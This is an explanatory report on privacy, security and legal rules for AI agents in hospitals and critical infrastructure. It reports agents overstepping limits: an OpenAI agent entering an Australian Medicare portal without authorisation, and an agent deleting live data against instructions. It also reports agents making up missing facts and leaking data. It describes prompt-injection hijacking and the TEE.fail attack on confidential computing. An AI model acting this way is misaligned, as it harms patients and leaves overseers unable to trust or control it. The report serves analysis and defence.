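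ToolMinimize reduced privacy exposure by 81–92% across 307 calls by three older models, and every rewritten call was still valid. It typically added less than two milliseconds. But the rewritten calls can be less useful, because ToolMinimize gives sensitive calendar entries a generic title, and a patient with three appointments on the same day might not know which is which. In one test, its detector also found only 43% of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses.

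Restricting an agent's data can also backfire, since an agent that lacks a fact may look for it in more sensitive files. In the *GapLeak* tests, the average rate of unauthorised disclosure was about 37%. When told which sources and fields were off limits, the agents completed only 30% of tasks, and 77% of those still involved a disclosure. A check just before the agent submitted the form removed more than 96% of the unauthorised disclosures without further reducing task completion.

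When a job application required an email address that the models didn't have, three of the six made one up in every run. A hospital agent that makes up missing allergy information could do more harm than one that reads more data than it needs, so agents with restricted access to data need an easy way to report that something is missing.

The *GapLeak* researchers decided in advance which fields each task required. This is practical for a hospital's own forms but not for every website an agent might visit. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists two related unsolved problems: how to work out which data a request in ordinary language requires, and how to limit an agent's tools when nobody yet knows what it will need.

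### Should a prescription AI read the full record?

Utah officials faced this problem in May 2026. Doctronic's AI has access only to records of what pharmacies have dispensed, and critics wanted it to have each patient's full health record as well. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three options in its memorandum.

- **Option A:** Require the full record. Patients whose record Doctronic couldn't retrieve would need a free video appointment, after which Doctronic would start a record of its own.
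- **Option B:** Encourage patients to share their record or book the appointment, and record the reason if they decline both.
- **Option C:** Change nothing.

The safety argument for the full record is strong. The record can show declining kidney function in a patient who takes metformin for diabetes, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in one who takes an antidepressant, a pregnancy, or a bad reaction to a single dose. The office concedes that this history matters most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's pilot mainly treats.

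The office still chose Option B. It pointed to the drugs it had already excluded and argued that other ways of getting a refill also rely on limited information. For example, a Utah pharmacist can provide an emergency refill of up to 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without hearing from the prescriber. Option A would also have made access harder for people without a regular doctor, who make up 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

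The memorandum mentions privacy only as one of several reasons a patient might decline. But a full record can contain psychiatric diagnoses, past pregnancies and a doctor's suspicion that the patient is passing medicine on to others. If the AI reads all this to renew a blood pressure prescription, the text may also end up with the model company and in Doctronic's logs. The notes also give attackers another place to hide instructions.

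No data exist on how many bad renewals retrieving the full record would prevent, or how many patients' private information it would expose. The pilot's early results allow a rough estimate of the benefit. Reviewing doctors wanted more information in 9% of the cases where the AI recommended renewal. Retrieving the full record in all of those cases would therefore expose about 11 patients' histories for each case in which a doctor wanted more information.

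A narrower design could probably provide most of the safety benefit. Pharmacists would list the facts that matter for each drug, and ordinary code would fetch only those, such as the latest kidney test for metformin. A separate model with no tools could read the recent notes and answer yes or no to whether anyone had stopped the drug. The AI deciding whether to renew a blood pressure pill would then never see the patient's psychiatric notes. Nobody has tested this design for renewals, and it would miss any danger that the pharmacists forgot to list.

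### Local processing and confidential computing

Even after minimisation, a model has to read some personal data. Running the model on the user's device or the hospital's own computers keeps that data from the model company, but small models are less capable and downloadable ones tend to be easier to hijack.

A compromise is to remove sensitive data locally and send the rest to a stronger model elsewhere. *MINIM* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) does this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A local program scores each item on the screen for how sensitive it is and how necessary it is for the task. It then removes items such as login codes and private notifications before the screen's contents leave the device. This substantially reduced leaks in tests on realistic websites, but it can't protect sensitive items that the remote model needs.

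Confidential computing is meant to protect data even on someone else's computer. It works roughly as follows.

1. A server's processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts the memory it uses. The company that runs the server shouldn't be able to read it.
2. The processor measures the software in that area and signs a statement identifying it. This statement is an attestation.
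3. The user's device verifies the signature and checks that it trusts this software.
4. If so, the device encrypts the request in a way that only the protected area can decrypt.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is a current example. Neowin's *Apple is expanding Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centers* explains that it handles requests too complex to run entirely on the user's device. It originally ran only on Apple's own chips, but in June 2026 Apple announced that it would also run on Google's cloud. WinBuzzer's *How Apple Uses Google Gemini Models With Apple Intelligence Private Cloud Compute* (2026) reports that the Google-hosted version combines confidential-computing hardware from Intel and NVIDIA with a Google security chip. Apple promises to use personal data only for the immediate request and not to store it.

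According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple devices will trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved, so Google shouldn't be able to substitute a version that records requests. Apple also says it will publish the software for inspection, which matters because an attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is safe. The protections on Google's cloud were due to arrive gradually during a summer preview, so early users may not have had all of them.

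The hardware has weaknesses too. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published an attack called TEE.fail. SecurityWeek explains that the attacker places a small device between a server's processor and its memory, records the traffic and extracts secret keys from it. The Hacker News (2025) reports that these included attestation keys from fully updated machines. With such a key, an attacker could make an unprotected server appear to protect a user's data. The researchers also used the stolen keys to defeat NVIDIA's version of this protection.

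The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of the core of its operating system, so an ordinary criminal couldn't do this over the internet. But Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as cheap, simple and possible in about three minutes. Confidential computing is supposed to protect data from the company that runs the server, but that company's staff can have the access the attack requires. A hospital that uses it therefore still has to trust the data centre's staff and physical security.

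TEE.fail broke Intel and NVIDIA technologies of the kind Apple now uses on Google's cloud. It predates Apple's announcement of that service, so its results don't show whether the attack would work there.

Confidential computing also can't stop an agent from misusing data it is allowed to read. If a hijacked agent emails a patient's record to a stranger, the record leaves the protected area through an approved tool.

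### Why differential privacy suits statistics but not patient care

Differential privacy protects people whose data goes into a statistic or a trained model. It adds randomness to a calculation so that one person's data can hardly change the probability of any result. Formally, a randomised procedure M is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set of possible results S and every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person can change the probabilities, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, for example, one person's data can multiply the probability of a result by at most 1.105.

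Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many patients asked its agent about HIV, and the true number is 412. To achieve ε = 0.1, it can add random noise that shifts the count up or down by about 10 on average, and publish, say, 405. The figure is still useful for planning but reveals almost nothing about whether a particular patient asked. Developers can similarly add noise while training a model on patient records, which limits how much the model can memorise about any one patient. But the guarantee weakens with every release. Fifty statistics at ε = 0.1 can add up to ε = 5, which means one person's data could make a given set of published results up to 148 times as likely.

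By contrast, an agent that treats one patient should give answers that depend heavily on that patient's record. Suppose it must report whether she is allergic to penicillin, and she is allergic in dataset D but not in D′. If the agent is right with probability p in both cases, it reports an allergy with probability p for D and 1 − p for D′, so differential privacy requires p ≤ e^ε(1 − p) + δ.

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, p can be at most 73%, so the agent would be wrong about the allergy more than a quarter of the time. Being right 99% of the time would require an ε of about 4.6. One record could then change a probability 99-fold, so the privacy guarantee would hide very little about that record. Bagdasarian and colleagues object similarly to adding noise to a user's data before an agent reads it, because the noise makes the agent less useful whatever the task.

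### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law, and the UK has its own version. Two data protection authorities, Spain's AEPD and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published papers on agents in early 2026. Neither paper creates new law. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO describes its report as early thinking, not formal guidance.

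AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) treats an agent as a means of doing a job, like an office assistant or an outside travel agency. An organisation can therefore start by asking what the law would require if a person did the same work with the same data. It then has to consider what the agent adds, such as more recipients, more copies and new automated decisions.

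The organisation must also decide who is responsible for the data. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. If a hospital's agent sends patients' messages to an outside model company, the hospital is the controller and the model company is normally its processor, under a contract that limits what it may do. An insurer that receives a bill from the agent is a separate controller. A service that gives train times and can't link the request to anyone has no role under the GDPR. If the model company also wants to train its own models on the messages, that new purpose needs its own legal basis.

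Purpose limits are harder to apply to an agent that can do many kinds of task. ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* warns that organisations may define their purposes too broadly in order to cover every possible task. It also says they shouldn't give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. Software can partly enforce these limits. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) describes purpose-based access control, in which a database checks each request against the purpose for which the organisation collected the data. In the earlier chemotherapy example, this check could have stopped the shift-planning agent from reading parking receipts that the employer had collected to pay expenses.

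A data protection impact assessment is a written study of the risks a project poses to people and how the organisation will reduce them. AEPD says that using an agent doesn't automatically require one, but that an organisation should review any existing assessment when it adds an agent. The GDPR generally requires an assessment for large-scale use of health data, so most hospitals would need one even without an agent.

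Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made without meaningful human involvement that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An agent that sends employees summaries of upcoming events doesn't make such decisions. A prescription AI that refused renewals without a doctor's review probably would, because a patient could go without medicine. If the decision uses health data, Article 22 normally requires the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The UK has since changed its rules on automated decisions, and the ICO is updating its guidance to match.

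Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. The AEPD says the reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome, the skill to judge it, independence from pressure, the relevant information and enough time. A clerk who approves hundreds of an agent's decisions a day may lack most of these.

People can also ask an organisation to erase their data, and AEPD says agents' memories and logs must be designed from the start to allow this. The right has exceptions. A hospital usually has to keep medical records for a legally fixed period, so it could refuse to delete a patient's message about her HIV medicine. It would have a much weaker reason to keep the agent's own note that she prefers afternoon appointments because of that medicine. To find the note, the hospital needs each memory to be labelled with the patient it concerns. It could avoid most of the problem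 by having the agent save only that she prefers afternoons.

### Vendor duties under HIPAA

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Its health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers most healthcare providers, health insurers and the companies, called business associates, that handle identifiable patient data for them. A hospital that lets an outside company's agent read patient records must first sign an agreement that limits how the company may use them. HIPAA also directly requires the company to secure electronic records, report breaches to the hospital within 60 days of discovering them, and make its subcontractors accept the same restrictions.

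An agent's supplier, the company that hosts its model and the company that stores its logs may all need agreements if they handle patient data. HIPAA usually doesn't protect a patient who describes her symptoms to a general chatbot on her own, because the chatbot's owner isn't acting for a hospital or insurer.

HIPAA's version of data minimisation, the minimum necessary rule, doesn't apply when a healthcare provider requests records for treatment, so it probably wouldn't have limited how much of a patient's record Doctronic could request. HIPAA lets patients see their records and ask for corrections, but it gives them no general right to have data erased.

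### Security logs and patient privacy

The AEPD recommends keeping detailed logs to trace and audit an agent's actions, but warns that they can become "hyper-surveillance" of the staff who use the agent.

The risk is greatest when several departments share one model. Its log could combine questions about a nurse's sick leave, a patient's HIV treatment and a colleague's disciplinary hearing. The AEPD suggests that shared components record only the source and type of each request. The organisation can then keep any necessary content in a separate log for each kind of work, under the responsible department's rules.

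Redaction removes personal details before the software saves a log entry. When the patient moves her blood test, for example, the log could record the time, the agent, the calendar tool and a code in place of her name. Her reason for moving it isn't needed. The hospital should store the key that links codes to patients separately from the log. Automatic redaction will miss some details, as ToolMinimize's detector did, and a rare combination of dates and clinics could still identify someone.

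Redacted entries won't be enough for some investigations, because the exact words of a malicious email may be the only evidence of how an attacker took control. A hospital could keep the full text in a separate encrypted log, require two authorised people to open it, and record each access. This makes casual snooping harder, but it won't stop two authorised people from abusing their access together.

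How long an organisation should keep the full text depends partly on how quickly it notices attacks. A 30-day log would have covered the whole Drift theft, which Google warned about 18 days after it began, but it would have deleted records of the first two weeks of the Instagram attacks, which Meta took 44 days to discover. A hospital can reduce this problem by keeping the redacted log for longer than the full text, and by stopping automatic deletion as soon as anyone suspects an attack.

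Some decisions justify keeping more data. AEPD suggests saving the inputs to a decision so that the organisation can run it again and examine the result. A patient who is refused a prescription may be unable to challenge the refusal without those inputs, so the hospital has good reason to keep them at least until the deadline for complaints has passed. It rarely needs to do the same for a rescheduled blood test.

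## Government guidance and law for agents in critical sectors

Most of the security laws that cover AI agents in hospitals and banks were written before such agents existed. Like the GDPR and HIPAA, these laws set duties for the organisation, which then has to work out what those duties require of its software. The most detailed government guidance on agents is voluntary.

### The joint guidance of May 2026

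On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, including the Australian Signals Directorate, published the joint guidance on agents cited in earlier sections. A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), describes it as the five countries' first joint guidance specifically about agents. The agencies divide the risks into five kinds.

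| Risk | What goes wrong | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | Least privilege, short-lived keys |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is weak, for example because the system checks permissions only at start-up | A check on every request, separate zones for risky agents |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it | Explicit limits, human approval for high-impact actions |
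| Structure | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | Isolation, approved tools, limits on resource use |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which component caused an action | Complete logs that agents cannot alter |

Some of these failures can happen without an attacker. An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might switch off security updates because they require restarts. A small planning fault can make a group of agents pass an unclear task back and forth until the system slows down. One agent may then make up a result that the others accept as true.

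The agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. They also want a person to review any request to delete logs, and the agent to stop and ask when it is uncertain. These controls work outside the model, which matters because an agent may not follow written instructions. Crowell & Moring mention a technology company whose agent deleted live data while trying to fix a problem, despite instructions not to guess or run destructive commands.

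The agencies also advise organisations to consider whether they need an agent at all. If hospital staff spend hours copying figures into a report that nobody reads, the agencies would rather the hospital drop the report than automate it.

### Low-risk tasks and mission-critical work

The guidance's strictest advice is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this rules out the hospital scheduling agent, which reads discharge summaries, and the water company's purchasing agent, which reads confidential bids. Yet the document begins by stating that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in critical infrastructure and defence.

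Both statements can be true, since an agent could do low-risk work at a critical site, such as planning the cleaning rota at a power station. But the agencies also recommend that several agents and a person approve any high-stakes action, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. The agencies seem to expect many organisations to use agents for riskier work than they advise.

There is a reasonable case for using agents more widely than the guidance advises. Data sensitivity is only a rough guide to the danger, which also depends on what the agent can do. An agent that reads discharge summaries but can only book appointments is much safer than one that reads them and can email anyone. Not using an agent has risks too, because busy staff also forget to book blood tests. The guidance doesn't compare an agent's mistakes with those of the people it would replace.

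Speed is another argument, particularly for cyber defence. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, claims attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected weakness and now take about 10 hours. The report doesn't explain how these figures were calculated, but if 10 hours is even roughly right, a hospital that installs updates weekly will often be too late. An agent that installs them within the hour needs powerful access to important systems, so its task isn't low-risk.

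The agencies' best argument against giving agents more power is that nobody can yet measure the danger well. They warn that current tests of agents can miss critical security problems and only partly reflect real conditions.

The guidance also recommends that an organisation give an agent limited access at first, widen it as evidence accumulates and narrow it again after failures. This is a better long-term rule than the literal ban. The updating agent, for example, could start on spare computers, then move to office machines that staff can easily restore, and only later reach the records system.

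### What European law requires

The guidance is not legally binding and includes a disclaimer that it isn't legal advice. A hospital doesn't break the law by ignoring it, but a court might later treat the guidance as evidence of what a careful hospital would have done.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its rules for high-risk systems come closest to regulating an agent itself. A high-risk system must keep logs, allow effective human oversight and resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour or output by exploiting weaknesses. That last requirement appears to cover prompt injection, though the Act doesn't mention it by name.

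These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Many agents will remain outside the high-risk rules even then. The Act classifies a system by what it is for, not by how independently it acts, although Crowell & Moring write that it classifies high-autonomy agents as high-risk. An agent that assesses whether people can repay a loan is high-risk, as is AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity. A water company's purchasing agent isn't, even though it could leak every supplier's bid. An appointment-booking agent probably isn't either, unless it decides which emergency patients to treat first.

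Other parts of the Act already apply. Since August 2026, suppliers of AI systems that talk to people have generally had to make clear that those people are dealing with AI. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them with simulated attacks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties may improve the model inside a hospital's agent, but they don't control which records the hospital connects to the agent.

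Two broader EU laws matter more to most operators today. NIS2, a directive that takes effect through national laws, covers most medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, water, health and public administration. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied directly to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. The table compares these laws with two US laws.

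| Rule | Reaches the agent itself | Reaches the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Logging, human oversight, resistance to attack | Follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, usually keep logs for at least six months |
| NIS2 | Nothing specific to AI | Manage security risks, including suppliers, and report significant incidents |
| DORA | Nothing specific to AI | Protect and test IT systems, control supplier contracts, report major incidents |
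| US power grid standards (NERC CIP) | Nothing specific to AI | Restrict access to critical grid systems and to sensitive information about them |
| HIPAA | Only programs with granted access rights may reach patient records | Assess and reduce security risks |

NIS2 never mentions agents, but it could still affect how a company uses one. If the water company's agent emailed the rival bids to a stranger, a regulator could ask why the agent could email any address, and whether the company had assessed the risk from suppliers' documents. The maximum fine for the most important organisations is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But NIS2 has no rule on how to separate untrusted text from an agent's tools.

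DORA is more explicit about suppliers. A bank remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations when it buys IT services from another company, including a service that runs its agent. Its contract must require the supplier to help when an incident affects the service. If the agent supports a critical function, such as payments, the bank also needs the right to inspect the supplier.

### US sector rules and NIST's work

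The United States has no single equivalent of NIS2. Banks must tell their federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer incident has seriously disrupted their work. An agent's leak of a few customers' records might not meet that threshold, although other laws could require the bank to tell the customers.

The power grid has detailed mandatory standards, which can restrict an office agent's access to the network diagrams that attackers want. Water has much weaker rules. Federal law requires all but the smallest community water systems to assess risks to their electronic equipment, but it sets no security standards like the grid's. A water company could therefore connect an agent to its pumps with far less federal scrutiny than a power company would face for connecting one to grid equipment. Once CISA's final rule takes effect, a 2022 law known as CIRCIA will require critical-infrastructure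 organisations to report substantial cyber incidents to the agency within 72 hours.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards that are usually voluntary but are often adopted in contracts and by regulators. In early 2026, it asked the public how to secure agents and published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. The paper proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could let an organisation recognise an agent and limit what it may do for a particular user. NIST also launched a broader initiative on agent standards in February. Crowell & Moring reported in May that NIST's guidance and standards for agents were still under development, so a hospital could not yet include a finished NIST agent standard in a contract.

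Government purchasing rules may make some of this advice binding before new legislation does. The US Department of Defense plans mandatory security requirements for the AI it buys, and Congress has told it to draw on existing cybersecurity documents as far as possible. Crowell & Moring expects the May guidance to influence those requirements. A proposed clause for civilian contracts would require AI suppliers to keep logs and other evidence for at least 90 days after a security incident that involves government data.

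### The Medicare portal incident

The best public test of incident reporting for agents is the June 2026 case in which an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government statistics portal without authorisation. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model and had set it to research public medical spending. No outside attacker had hijacked the agent. In a statement quoted by Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the company said its models "took actions we did not intend".

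The portal publishes statistics about Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare. In it, OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and written a small test file to the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, other personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said in September that the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information, though investigations were continuing.

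Emails and text messages tabled in parliament in November show how slowly the news travelled. The table uses Australian dates, so it begins on 19 June, while OpenAI's account and some news reports give 18 June.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
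| 11 September | Staff open the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and informs the Australian Signals Directorate |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of it |
| 24 September | The government makes the incident public |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports the referral to the Signals Directorate, and Information Age gives the other dates up to 19 September.

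Albanese criticised OpenAI for taking until September to notify the government. OpenAI's email came 83 days after the intrusion. About 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and another 29 passed before it sent the email. A strict three-day reporting deadline would have shortened the wait by about 26 days. The longer delay occurred because OpenAI was slow to detect the intrusion and the government's own systems missed it. Reporting rules can't shorten that delay unless they also require monitoring.

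The government's handling added further delay. Services Australia found the email in a daily inbox check, but the prime minister's office did not learn of the incident until nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The agency has also been slow to report its own breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator over seven financial years. The agency had known about 117 of them (71%) for at least 50 days before reporting them.

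European rules might not have produced a report about this incident either. NIS2 requires an organisation to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident that affects its own services, so OpenAI would have owed no report for an intrusion into someone else's system. Reading non-sensitive files without disrupting a service might not count as significant anyway. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident focuses on outcomes such as injury, major disruption or breaches of fundamental rights, so it would probably not cover this case.

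The gap also matters for hijacked agents. If an attacker takes over a bank's agent and uses it to break into a hospital, the bank or the model company may notice first, but the hospital has the clearest duty to report. A rule for agents therefore needs to require whoever discovers the intrusion to tell the victim.

### What Australia did next

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon said staff had treated the intrusion as a technical matter and contacted their technical counterparts. OpenAI now notifies those affected even before it fully understands an incident. It had told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours. This is encouraging, though the company was under intense scrutiny at the time.

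OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting and acknowledged that disclosure was currently at their own discretion, according to the Czech news report *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* from ČT24. In September, OpenAI had said that the AI community lacked a clear standard for reporting misalignment (AI behaviour that departs from what its developers intended), according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

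On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government published the recommendations but not the findings, so outsiders can't check whether the remedies address what went wrong. One recommendation is to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. Albanese went further and announced that reporting would become compulsory.

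The government also plans a regulator that can test models independently and impose large penalties. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, which is sensible because a company that expects a fine for every report has a reason not to look closely at its own logs. These plans are not yet law. ČT24 reports that the AI bill is due in parliament in 2027, and HeadTopics reports that the length of the reporting period is still unclear.

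OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty. HeadTopics states that the agent broke no current law, citing the Australian Federal Police, but the police said only that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. No court has ruled on whether the intrusion was legal.

### Who answers for a hijacked agent

Suppose an attacker plants a paragraph in a referral letter, and it makes a hospital's agent send a patient's record to a stranger. The attacker is to blame but may be impossible to find. The agent can't be sued, so the patient will seek redress from the hospital, the company that supplied the agent or the developer of its model.

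The hospital is the party most likely to be held responsible. Privacy and security regulators already hold it accountable for its systems, and courts may do the same. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer for false advice from its website's chatbot, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was a small claim involving no attacker, and the decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but its reasoning would apply naturally to an agent.

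A hospital could still argue that it took reasonable care and that a criminal defeated its safeguards. That argument has been weaker since December 2025, when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection might never be properly fixed. A hospital that gave one agent access to patient records, outsiders' letters and unrestricted email after that warning would struggle to call the attack unforeseeable. It would have a much better defence if it had let the agent email only addresses in the hospital's own directory.

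The supplier's liability to the hospital for the agent depends mainly on their contract, which may limit damages to a small sum, as Doctronic's terms once did for patients. The supplier's legal position is weak if it promised a protection that didn't exist, but stronger if the hospital switched off an approval step or connected a tool against its advice.

The model developer is usually the hardest to hold liable, because it may have no contract with the hospital and no control over the agent's permissions. A new EU product liability directive could change this for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and can make the maker of a defective component, which could include a model, liable. An attacker's involvement doesn't by itself reduce the maker's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm. But the directive covers only people who suffer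 injury, property damage or the loss of personal files. A patient given the wrong dose might have a claim, but a bank that lost money or a patient whose only harm was the disclosure of a record would not.

Courts still have to decide whether a model is defective because it follows instructions planted in text it reads. A developer could argue that every model has this weakness and that customers know it. A claimant could reply that some models resist these attacks far better than others, as the Gray Swan contests show. On that view, a model far below the best available is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Either side would need evidence of what the agent read and which component failed, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents' scattered logs can make this hard to reconstruct.

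Businesses can settle much of the uncertainty between themselves in advance. The hospital's contract could specify who pays after a hijacking, how quickly the supplier must report it, and who keeps the logs. The patient isn't a party to that contract, so she may have to sue the hospital first, and the hospital would then have to recover the money from the others.
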